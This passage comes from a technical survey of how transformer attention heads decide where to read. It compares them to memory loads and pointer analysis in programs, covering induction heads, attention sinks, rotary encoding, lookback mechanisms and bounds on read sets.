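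Although the two circuits are separate in the algebra, training may fit them to each other. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in an 18-layer model by training two kinds of simplified substitute for an attention layer. The first kind learned what information to move and where to move it at the same time. The second had to move features that a sparse autoencoder had found without regard to attention. The second kind was harder to interpret, and it mostly reproduced the layer no better than the first, or substantially worse. The researchers concluded that what to move and where to move it are probably linked, but they presented the work as preliminary.

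The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that a single head performs a read. When Jermyn and colleagues required each feature to pass through one head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. A lookup that a person could describe in one phrase may therefore be spread over several heads, whereas a load is always one instruction.

### Content and location in earlier memory networks

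Neural networks that read from memory by matching contents are older than the transformer. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) connected a network, called the controller, to an external memory table with one vector in each row. To read by content, the controller produces a vector, compares it with every row, and applies a softmax to the similarities to get weights. It then receives the weighted average of the rows. Graves and colleagues deliberately made these reads "blurry" because training makes small adjustments, which only works if the result changes smoothly with the address.

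"Neural Turing Machines" also describes a way for the controller to read by location. The controller can take the weights from its previous read and shift them to the next row, which lets it step through the memory in order. The paper argues for having both methods because a procedure that multiplies x by y has to work for any two numbers, so it must find x by a name or address rather than by its value. In principle, reading by content is more general, because a row can include its own location in its contents. In the paper's experiments, however, the network generalized properly on some tasks only when location-based reads were built in.

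Shifting could blur a read across rows, which does not happen with ordinary addresses. If the controller gives a weight of 0.8 to a shift of one row and 0.1 to each neighboring shift, a read focused on one row spreads over three, and repeated shifts spread it further. The controller therefore had another setting to sharpen the weights again.

Two years later, *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) divided each memory cell into a trainable address vector and a content vector, much like the later split into keys and values. Transformers kept only content-based reading. Vaswani and colleagues used the general solution that Graves and colleagues had described, adding a vector that encodes each token's location to the token's own vector so that heads could match on location as part of the content.

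Another line of work began with Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recover the one that best resembles a cue. The classical version can store only about 0.14 patterns per dimension, even if one tolerates small errors. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version with continuous values whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If X is the matrix of stored patterns and ξ is the cue, the network replaces the cue with

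`new ξ = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)`

where β sets how sharply the network favors the best match. Setting β to 1/√d, computing the cue and patterns with W_Q and W_K, and multiplying the result by a value matrix turns this into transformer attention.

The equivalence comes with a theory of when a lookup succeeds. Ramsauer and colleagues define a pattern's separation as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other stored pattern. They prove that the error of retrieving a pattern in one step falls exponentially as its separation grows, while their bound on the error grows only in proportion to the number of patterns. If several patterns resemble one another but not the rest, the network settles near their average, as in the example of Sally and Jane. If no pattern stands out, it returns roughly the average of all the patterns. According to Ramsauer and colleagues, heads in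 the first layers of transformers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers average over smaller groups. However, their guarantees are about recovering a stored key, whereas a head returns a value, so a well-separated key ensures that the head reads from the right position but not that the value there is useful.

### What the weights fix in the first layer

In the first layer, the residual stream at a position contains only the token's vector and, in some models, a vector for its location. Anyone with the weights can therefore calculate in advance how any token would score any other. Elhage and colleagues do this by multiplying W_QK by the table of token vectors on both sides, which gives a matrix with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries. They compare understanding this matrix to knowing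 what it means to query a large database. The method is understood, but there are too many entries for anyone to hold in their head.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of this calculation for GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. It includes the rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues left out, and it splits each first-layer score into six terms. Four terms each pair the token or location of the reading position with the token or location of the position read. The other two depend only on the position read, one on its token and one on its location. These two exist because GPT-2 adds a constant vector, called a bias, to every query, which gives some keys a higher score no matter which token is reading.

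The token-to-token term shows that some heads link the pieces of split words. GPT-2 stores "Libertarian" as "Liber" and "tarian", and in head 4, "Liber" scores highest for "tarian" out of all 50,257 tokens. In head 7, the three highest-scoring tokens for " Jackson" are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Head 1 instead scores copies of the current token highest. Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with counts of neighboring tokens in a large collection of web text. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 reached 0.88, so its scores largely pick out pairs that often occur together.

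The location terms favor nearby positions, so they predict that a head will read mostly from nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues tested this by running the model on real text and recording where position 500 read from. Head 7 matched the prediction, putting most of its weight on the nearest tokens. Head 1 did not, because its token-to-token scores range over about 150 points and its location-to-location scores over only about 40. A prediction from one term can therefore fail when another term varies more, even though all the terms come from the same weights.

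The calculation shows that "tarian" will favor "Liber", but where the head reads also depends on whether "Liber" is in the text, how far back it is, and what else competes with it. After the first layer, the weights alone are no longer enough to work out which tokens match, because the residual stream also includes information that earlier heads brought from other positions.

### Heads that read by position

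Some heads need much less information about the text. A head that always reads from the previous position resembles a load from a fixed stack offset, such as `[esp+4]`. The address varies but stays a fixed distance from a known reference point. Value-set analysis resolved nearly all accesses of that kind, and the read set of such a head is just as easy to state.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) made the distinction precise in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head acts positionally on an input if shuffling the contents of the earlier positions leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if the scores move with the contents. They proved that a head can do both only if it gives all those positions the same score, so it doesn't select among them.

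To measure this in real models, they used prompts with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They then swapped blocks of the prompt and recorded whether the attention weights moved. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families, they found heads of both kinds, and the difference was closely related to how these models encode position.

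All these models use rotary position encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Instead, the model groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Two arrows that have both turned by the same amount keep the same angle between them, so only the distance between the positions affects the score. For a query at position i and a key at position j, leaving out the scaling, the score is

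`score = qᵀ R^(j−i) k`

where R is the rotation for a single step. Each pair of entries has its own speed. In the standard version, the fastest turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

Suppose that a query arrow and a key arrow point the same way when the key is exactly one position back. The pair's contribution to the score is then proportional to the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For the fastest pair, this cosine is 1 at the previous position, 0.54 at the current position and at two positions back, and −0.42 at three back. For the slowest pair, it is still 0.995 a thousand positions further back. Fast pairs can therefore help pick out a particular distance, while slow pairs can match content almost regardless of distance. The fastest pair can't single out the previous position alone, because its arrows are six radians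 apart at seven positions back, which is almost a full turn and gives a cosine of 0.96. Other pairs complete their turns at different distances, so together they single out the previous position.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that, for any fixed maximum length, a rotary head can put as much of its weight as desired on the previous position. A head without position information cannot do this, because repeated tokens have identical keys. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, they found two heads that closely match their construction. One reads from the previous position and the other from its own position, and both rely on the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions. They could not explain why a model would learn a head that reads only from its own position, and suggested that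 it might be a bug of training.

Most of Gemma's query and key length is in the slow pairs, which suits content matching but can fail over long texts. Meta's Llama 3 accepts 128,000 tokens, and at the standard speeds even its slowest pair would make about two full turns over that distance. A matching key could then point the wrong way simply because it was far back. Meta slowed the rotation by a factor of 50. Barbero and colleagues left the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated in a model of 2 billion parameters. Its perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 4.463 to 4.441. This fits their explanation, although they tested it only with texts of up to 8,000 tokens.

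### When nothing matches

A program can branch around a load it doesn't need, but a head runs at every position, and its weights must add up to one even if there is nothing worth reading. In most models, heads then put much of their weight on the first position, which usually holds a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in Gemma 7B that behaves like an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, as it is for the "m" in "I'm", the head reads from the apostrophe. Otherwise, it reads from the marker at the start. In their example, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so reading from the marker adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80 percent of the attention on a typical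 prompt went to the marker. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a lower average of 46.7 percent across the layers of a 15-billion-parameter model, with 83 percent in one layer.

For some tasks, a sink is unavoidable. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task where the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that any single-layer softmax model that does this with a small enough error must put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. The head could output zero by giving all the other tokens a value of zero, but then it would have nothing to average at the trigger. For deeper models, the paper proves only that at least one layer must put nearly all its weight on the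 first token at some position. It also constructs a model that solves the task without a sink, using a kind of attention whose weights don't have to add up to one.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in that model to the query bias. The first layer's MLP transforms the first position's encoding, which then produces keys that align with the bias in most later heads, so every query gives that position a high score. In texts of 40 tokens, positions in the second half gave the first position an average weight of 0.563 in the layers studied. Replacing the first position's encoding with the second's reduced this to 0.017, while erasing the first token's own vector left it almost unchanged, at 0.561. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position, not on the token there. Many other models have sinks but no query bias, so they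 must use a different mechanism.

Training a model with an explicit alternative to the sink doesn't always remove the sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, a June 2026 paper on a model whose heads read only from selected positions, reports adding a learned score that competes with the real positions but belongs to none of them. The score absorbed much of the weight in some heads, but others still used the first token, and the final design omitted the score.

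Sinks are easier to analyze than other reads. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that the first position can attend only to itself. So if every text starts with the same marker, that position's key and value in each layer are the same in every run, and an analysis can compute them in advance. But sinks also make attention weights a misleading measure of where information comes from. With almost any threshold on the weights, the first position is in most heads' read sets, even though those heads get very little information from it.

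### Known candidates and no indirect stores

When value-set analysis cannot work out an address, the load might read from anywhere in memory, whereas an attention head's possible targets are always known. A head at position 500 can read from exactly 500 positions, including its own, and an analysis only has to determine how the attention weight is distributed among them. Models with sparse attention reduce the number further, but they select the positions as they run, so an analysis of the model's weights would have to predict that selection as well.

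An attention head writes its output only to the position that issued the query. The transformer's designers chose this restriction. In the Neural Turing Machine, an earlier memory network, the controller computes weights over the memory rows for writing as well as reading. It then partly erases each row and adds new content in proportion to the row's weight. If two rows each have a weight of 0.5, each receives half the erasure and half the addition. An analysis of that network would have to work out where past writes went before it could determine what a read returns, as an analysis of C must do for stores through pointers.

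In a transformer, the destination of every write is known in advance, so the weak updates that make value-set analysis much less precise have no counterpart across positions. Causal masking also prevents later tokens from changing the vectors at earlier positions, so each layer computes one vector per position, which stays the same for the rest of the text. A transformer therefore already has the form that compilers often give programs to make data flow easier to trace, in which every variable receives a value only once.

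Writes to the same position can still interfere with each other, because all the heads and MLPs add to the same vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that the components of a large model produce far more outputs than this vector has dimensions. They also saw hints that some heads read from their own position and write back the negative of what they read, apparently to clear space. An analysis can identify which vector such a head changes, but it must still determine what information remains in that vector.

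The main disadvantage compared with a load is that small weights can add up, since softmax never gives a finite score a weight of exactly zero. In the first version of the example, Sally's position had a weight of 0.973. Adding 1,000 positions with a score of 0 lowers that weight to 0.285, although her key and the query have not changed. Each added position gets only about 0.0007. With a threshold of 0.01, the head's read set still contains only Sally's position, but 71 percent of the weight is now outside that set.

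## How earlier layers build the addresses that later heads use

In the array program, instruction 16 read from an address that instruction 15 had just loaded into edi. Attention heads after the first layer also depend on earlier reads. A load takes a single address from earlier instructions, whereas a head compares a query with keys, and earlier heads may have supplied part of both the query and the keys.

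### How heads combine

Consider a model with 12 heads in its first layer, and leave out the MLPs and the rescaling step. After that layer, the residual stream at each position is a sum of 13 parts: the token's own vector and the output of each head. A second-layer head at position q therefore scores position k as follows, leaving out the division by √d:

`score = (token + head outputs at q)ᵀ W_QK (token + head outputs at k)`

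The score is bilinear, so it splits into 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One term compares the two tokens, as in the first layer. The other 168 involve something a first-layer head fetched, so they also depend on where that head read.

Elhage and colleagues named three ways for an earlier head to feed a later one. The earlier head's output becomes part of the later head's query in Q-composition, key in K-composition, and value in V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head reads, while V-composition changes only what it passes on. If one head copies information from position 3 to position 7, and a later head copies it from 7 to 12, the pair acts like a single head that copies it from 3 to 12.

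In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. It was used only for induction.

### The induction head

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Brown" and later contains "Ada" again. A sensible guess for the next token is "Brown". More generally, the guess after "A B ... A" is B, and an induction head makes that guess by the following steps:

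1. In the first layer, a head at "Brown" reads from the previous position and records in Brown's residual stream that the previous token was "Ada".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" has a query that favors positions whose previous token was "Ada". The key at "Brown" matches.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which makes the model more likely to predict "Brown".

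Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The usual statistics of language can't help with random tokens, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token the last time it appeared. If the current token had not appeared before, they attended to the marker at the start of the text.

Models that store location in the residual stream could use another algorithm, which Elhage and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. One head would fetch the location of the earlier "Ada", and a later head would read from the next location. This is closer to what a C program does when it adds 4 to an address to reach the next array element.

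A model's weights can show that a head matches copied tokens. *Assign and Add* (2026) examined a small transformer that learned to add two variables whose values appear earlier in the input. Its first layer copies each variable's name to the constant that follows it, and copies the names of the two variables in the sum to the equals sign. Combining the first layer's OV weights with the second layer's QK weights gives a score for every pair of copied names, which is highest when the names are the same. The weights are therefore enough to predict which names will match only if we already know where the first-layer heads read.

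Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found that a few heads do this kind of work in models of very different sizes. In a model with 51 million parameters, removing four heads cut its accuracy at recalling a code word from about 96 to 20 percent, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. Xu trained that model six times from different random starting points, and different heads performed the recall each time. An analysis of one model's heads therefore may not apply even to the same model retrained on the same data.

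Xu also reports induction circuits of three to six heads in larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters. That evidence is weaker because the three largest models scored only 1 to 5 percent on the artificial induction test even before Xu removed any heads.

### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the key at "Brown" depends only on that token and its position. It is the same whether "Ada" or "James" comes before it, so a head at the second "Ada" cannot identify it as the token that followed "Ada". One-layer models can imitate induction only in special cases. Elhage and colleagues give the example of " Ralph", which is a single token when preceded by a space but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" can attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph", because the earlier token contains both pieces.

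Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, gave a short proof of this intuition. In the proof, Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i and wants to know Alice's i-th bit. Alice may send Bob one message, but she doesn't know i, so the message needs at least k bits.

Now interleave symbols from Bob with Alice's bits. Bob's i-th symbol is a question mark and his others are zeros, and another question mark goes at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is

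`0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?`

A model that performs induction must respond to the last question mark with whatever followed the earlier one, which is Alice's third bit.

In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. The scores and values at Alice's positions depend only on her own bits and their locations, not on Bob's neighboring symbols. Alice can therefore compute her part of the average without knowing i and send it to Bob with its total weight. Bob combines it with his own part and finishes running the model. Alice's message takes roughly h × m × p bits for h heads, vectors with m entries and p bits per entry. Since the message needs at least k bits, h × m × p must grow in proportion to the length of the input.

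The argument fails with a second layer, because the keys at Alice's positions can then depend on Bob's symbols. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads and entries, and its precision must grow only with the logarithm of the input length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough when a head must match the last several tokens rather than one. The one-layer result describes how the required model size grows with input length, so it doesn't rule out a very wide single layer that performs induction on short texts.

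### Chains of references

Some questions require a lookup that starts from the result of another lookup. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford and colleagues use the example string `baebcabebdea`, which ends in "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so one step of induction gives "b". The most recent "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two steps give "c".

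A transformer can follow a chain of references using fewer layers than the chain has steps. Once each position has found where its own reference leads, the next round of reads can cover two steps, and the round after that four. Sanford and colleagues showed that, if a standard conjecture about parallel computation holds, the number of layers must grow at least logarithmically with the number of steps.

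Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs made of variable assignments, such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`. Each program had 17 lines, and the last line named the variable whose value the model had to give. The chain to the answer had up to four steps, and other lines formed irrelevant chains. After training, the model answered more than 99.9 percent of new programs correctly.

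Wu and colleagues traced the number through the model using interchange interventions, also called activation patching. They ran the model on a second program that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. They then copied an internal vector from that run into the same place in the first run and checked whether the answer changed to the second program's number.

In most programs, the number moved along the chain, reaching the right-hand side of one line after another across layers 6 to 9 and the variable in the question by layer 10. Causal masking prevents the question from affecting earlier lines, so the model must have resolved those variables without information about which one the question would name. One head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model used similar representations for different steps. In four-step programs, the researchers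 could trace the number only as far as the second line, so the account is incomplete for the longest chains.

The model also kept a shortcut from early in training. Long chains tended to start near the top of the program, so the model at first favored numbers from the first two lines, which gave it 56 percent accuracy. Even after it learned to follow chains, it still copied the first line's number to the final position right after the first layers, and later layers overrode this number when it was wrong. A correct list of where the heads read would include this early read, even in programs where it had no effect on the answer.

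### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found similar lookups in three much larger models: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and two Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. Each test used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model answered correctly without intervention.

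Prakash and colleagues found a pattern they call a lookback. Earlier heads copy the same reference to two positions. The copy beside the needed information, the payload, serves as its address. The copy at the position that will need the payload serves as a pointer. A later head builds its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, and fetches the payload from the position whose address matches the pointer.

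In these stories, the references are ordering IDs, which represent whether a character, container or drink came first or second. The model needs two lookbacks to answer. The first matches the character and container in the question to the position of the right drink and fetches that drink's ordering ID. The second uses this ID to fetch the drink itself. The payload of the first lookback becomes the pointer for the second, just as instruction 15 fetched the address that instruction 16 used.

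The decisive experiment, on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, used pairs of stories with different answers. The original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. The paired story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final token, a colon, from the paired story into the original, one layer at a time.

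| Layer of the replacement | Answer | What the replaced vector held |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | a pointer to the first drink |
| after 56 | tea | the drink itself |

Beer is not the correct answer to either story. The model would have output tea if the inserted vector had already contained the answer, and coffee if it had contained nothing relevant. The answer "beer" makes sense only if the vector pointed to the first drink and later heads followed that pointer in the original story. Replacing the vector after layer 56 produced tea in all 80 cases, so the model fetches the drink between layers 52 and 56.

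In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues changed the reference at its source by replacing the vectors at the characters and containers. This replacement alone should change the pointer and the address together, so they still match and the answer stays the same. When the researchers also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34.

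Induction needs only one copying step, in which an earlier head copies "Ada" to the position of "Brown", because the second "Ada" is already at the position that does the reading. In a lookback, earlier heads supply both the pointer and the address, so it uses both Q-composition and K-composition. A lookback can also match on something abstract, such as "second drink", that does not appear as a token in the text.

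### Three kinds of reference

With only two characters, knowing whether something came first or second is enough to find it. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists and found that models combine three kinds of reference. A positional reference specifies a place in the list, a lexical reference specifies the item named in the question, and a reflexive reference points directly to the answer's token.

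Their main experiment made each kind of reference lead to a different answer. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers inserted the final token's vector from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer.

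| Reference carried by the inserted vector | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second pair | jam |
| Lexical: the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive: the token "pie" | pie |
| None that affects the answer | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten. The detailed results come from the smallest model, gemma-2-2b-it, with 20 groups of items. Positional references almost completely determined the answer when they pointed to the first or last group, but they explained only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups near the correct position, as if the positional information were only approximate.

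Causal masking helps explain why models need reflexive references. Consider "Tim loves tea" and the question "Who loves tea?" "Tim" comes before "tea", so its position cannot store what Tim loves for the question to match. An earlier head can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". The question's "tea" then fetches this pointer, and the final position uses it to find "Tim".

A vector that contains a pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from one that contains the answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt's answer to "cod", which did not appear in the first prompt. Inserting the second prompt's vector into the first just before retrieval no longer made the model answer "cod", but inserting it one layer later did. So the earlier vector held a pointer whose target was missing. In C, following an outdated pointer can return whatever now occupies that address.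 Here the lookup found no match, and the model used the positional reference instead.

The references also have different sources. The question's own token can supply a lexical reference, but a reflexive one has to come from an earlier read. Preventing the question's copy of an item from reading the same item in the list reduced accuracy to 6 percent on questions that relied on a reflexive reference. On questions that relied on a lexical reference, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even when that position could not read any item in the list.

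Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three references in a simple formula for the score of group i:

`score = positional curve centered on i_P + lexical bonus if i = i_L + reflexive bonus if i = i_R`

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three references point to. The positional curve is a bell curve, narrow near the ends of the list and wider in the middle. The fitted formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 means identical. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all 20 groups as equally likely. The 0.95 similarity is for probabilities averaged over 150 interventions per combination of groups, so the formula may predict individual prompts less well.

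The mix also changes with the surrounding text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler, lexical references had less effect, and positional information almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except in the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### Position encoding and the choice of reference

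All nine models in that study used rotary position encoding the same way at every layer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the experiment on 22 models, including nine hybrids that vary the encoding between layers. Positional references had the largest share of the three in every uniform model but in none of the hybrids. Their share ranged from 65 percent in the uniform Qwen2.5 72B to 22 percent in the hybrid Gemma 4 2B.

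The models differed in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models trained with the same settings. Restricting half of the layers to nearby text did not reduce the use of positional references. Also removing rotary encoding from the remaining layers lowered the ratio of positional to other references to 0.14, compared with 0.30 in the uniform model. This is evidence that position encoding is a cause of the shift. But even the uniform model used mostly lexical references on the one task tested, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the switch from mainly positional to mainly content-based reading.

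Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tried to change the positional reference directly. For lists of four facts, Zhou measured how the vector at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from one fact to another, and averaged this change over many lists. Suppose a new list says that Petra eats buckwheat and then that Freya eats amaranth. If the model is asked about Petra, adding the average change from the first fact to the second to the vector should make it answer "amaranth".

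Across all possible moves, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer in 84.1 percent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2 percent. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. The changes also combine approximately as offsets do, so moving from the first fact to the second and then to the third is like moving straight from the first to the third.

Zhou's results also show that the models count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 percent of such cases, the vector was closer to the one for the fact's place in the list than to the one for the name's place. The lower success rates for Gemma and Llama still leave much of their behavior unexplained. Replacing the whole vector with the one for the intended question worked in more than 90 percent of cases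 in all three models, so the full vector contains information that the average change misses.

### Changing a reference instead of the stored facts

Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and a later sentence swaps their contents. A C program would exchange the values at two memory locations. A transformer can't overwrite the earlier positions, but it could write an updated list at the position of the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, looked for such a list in four Gemma and Llama models and found little sign of it. Instead, the models combined the swap information with the question and redirected the pointer, so for a question about Box R they fetched "sock" from its original mention.

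A circuit of 38 of Gemma 2 9B's 672 heads answered with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of heads. Oh and Demberg then edited the references in the queries and keys of the heads that appeared to select the address. Editing only the queries or only the keys moved attention toward the other box and its object. Editing both together almost canceled the effect, as one would expect if the heads compare a pointer with an address.

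The evidence for this comparison is weaker in the other models. Gemma 3 12B showed a similar pattern, but the effects were much smaller. In both Llama models, changing the queries had little effect, and the effects of changing the queries and keys together did not cancel out. The Llama models may still redirect the read at question time, but matching a reference in the query against the same reference in the key does not fully explain how.

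Other work also suggests that models look facts up when they need them instead of maintaining a current list. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) argues that models gather the relevant information in parallel once they reach the question, rather than updating each object step by step. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested whether the colors a text had assigned to an object could be recovered at that object's position. The researchers could recover the object's own colors only slightly better than another object's, and the difference disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. They concluded that models reread the color from its source when a question requires it.

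### What a prediction of reads must track

Predicting a head's read beyond the first layer requires knowing the layer and what earlier heads have written at the reading position and at every position the head could read from. In Prakash and colleagues' experiment, the same colon held a pointer at layer 40 and a drink at layer 60. A description of that position that ignored layers would mix the two, much as a flow-insensitive analysis merges a variable's values from different points in a program.

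An analysis loses information if it records the possible pointers and possible addresses separately. Across many stories, the pointer may refer to the first or second drink, and so may the address that belongs to Carla. An analysis with only this information must conclude that a question about Carla could lead the head to either drink. But the head reads from the right one, because both references come from the same source and change together. Value-set analysis lost the same kind of information when it tracked eax and ecx separately, and recovered it by adding an equation that linked them.

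Andersen's solver had to repeat its passes because a new fact about one pointer could change what it had already worked out about another. A transformer runs each layer once, so an analysis can work through the layers in order without repeating passes. It can determine the first layer's reads, use them to determine what the second layer's queries and keys contain, and continue upward. But any imprecision carries into later layers. If a first-layer head might have read from any of 500 positions, the key it helped to build might describe any of 500 tokens.

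A pointer may also be hard to locate. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traced one in a model that answers questions about images. Replacing the vector at the word for a shape around layer 20 moved the pointer in 36 percent of cases, and replacing the vector at the final colon at layer 24 moved it in 79 percent. No single replacement between those two tokens changed the answer, because several positions carried the pointer together. Conversely, *Slot Machines* (2026) found that one position can hold information about both the current entity and the previous one. An analysis that assigned one reference to each position would miss both cases.

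## Bounding where a head can read over all inputs

Predicting reads layer by layer requires stating precisely where each head can read. The read set does this and, like aliasing, has a may version and a must version.

### May-read and must-read sets

Take a head, a reading position i, a set of inputs X and a threshold τ between 0 and 1. The two sets are:

`may-read = positions j ≤ i whose weight exceeds τ for some input in X`

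`must-read = positions j ≤ i whose weight exceeds τ for every input in X`

A sound analysis can include extra positions in the may-read set and leave positions out of the must-read set, but not the reverse. Adding inputs to X can only enlarge the may-read set and shrink the must-read set. Attention weights add up to one, so fewer than 1/τ positions can exceed the threshold τ on any single input. With a threshold of 0.1, a must-read set has at most nine members. The may-read set can still contain every visible position, because the head may read from different places on different inputs.

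For a head that always puts nearly all its weight on the previous position, the may-read and must-read sets both contain just that position. For the head that finds Aunt Sally's name, the sets are correct but not much use, because the name can appear anywhere. Over all texts, the may-read set contains every position and the must-read set is empty.

Value-set analysis labels a block of memory by the instruction that allocated it. An analysis of attention can similarly label positions by their role, such as "the position that holds the aunt's name". That label can belong to the must-read set even if the position's number changes from text to text, provided the analysis can prove that the head always reads the position with that role.

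### Checking every input

A transformer with fixed weights and a fixed context length has finitely many possible inputs, and each run ends after a fixed number of steps. Both read sets are therefore decidable, because one can run the model on every input sequence and record the attention weights. No such procedure exists for aliasing in arbitrary programs.

Enumerating every input is practical only for toy models. A model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens and four positions has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which a computer can check. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ texts of just four tokens, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 200 years. At GPT-2's full context length of 1,024 tokens, the number of texts has more than 4,800 digits.

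*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in the choice of method. It studies whether any input makes a given transformer produce a chosen output, which has the same form as whether any text makes a head exceed a threshold. With no limit on input length, the problem is undecidable for some transformers whose heads read only from the highest-scoring positions. A length limit makes it decidable, but it remains NP-hard for such models, like finding may-aliases with two levels of pointers. If the model stores every number in a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, the problem is decidable even without a length limit, but still intractable in the worst case.

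*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that the vectors in a fixed softmax transformer stay within a fixed bound no matter how long the input is, so a head's scores have a limited range. If they never differ by more than 10, even a position that outscores all the others by 10 gets a weight of only 1/(1 + (n − 1)e⁻¹⁰) among n positions, which falls below one half at about 22,000 positions. Beyond that length, the may-read set for a threshold of 0.5 is empty for every possible text.

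### Proofs for a model that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for a way to cover every input with less computation than enumeration. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They chose four because it was the longest input length at which they could still check every sequence and compare the results.

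The models learned a simple method in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it reads. Gross and colleagues showed this by calculating the score for every pair of tokens from the weights and splitting the resulting matrix into simpler components. The largest component was about 620 times as large as the next, so the matrix is close to rank one, meaning that multiplying one list of query strengths by one list of key strengths nearly reproduces it. The query strengths were almost the same for all tokens, so the scores hardly depend on which token is the query. The key strengths rose steadily with the number, adding an average of 1.236 to the score for each increase of one. Removing the contribution of a token's location to the scores left the accuracy almost unchanged.

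These facts allow an estimate of the head's least decisive read. If the largest number appears once and the number just below it fills the other three positions, the largest gets a weight of

`e^1.236 / (e^1.236 + 3) = 3.44 / 6.44 = 0.53`

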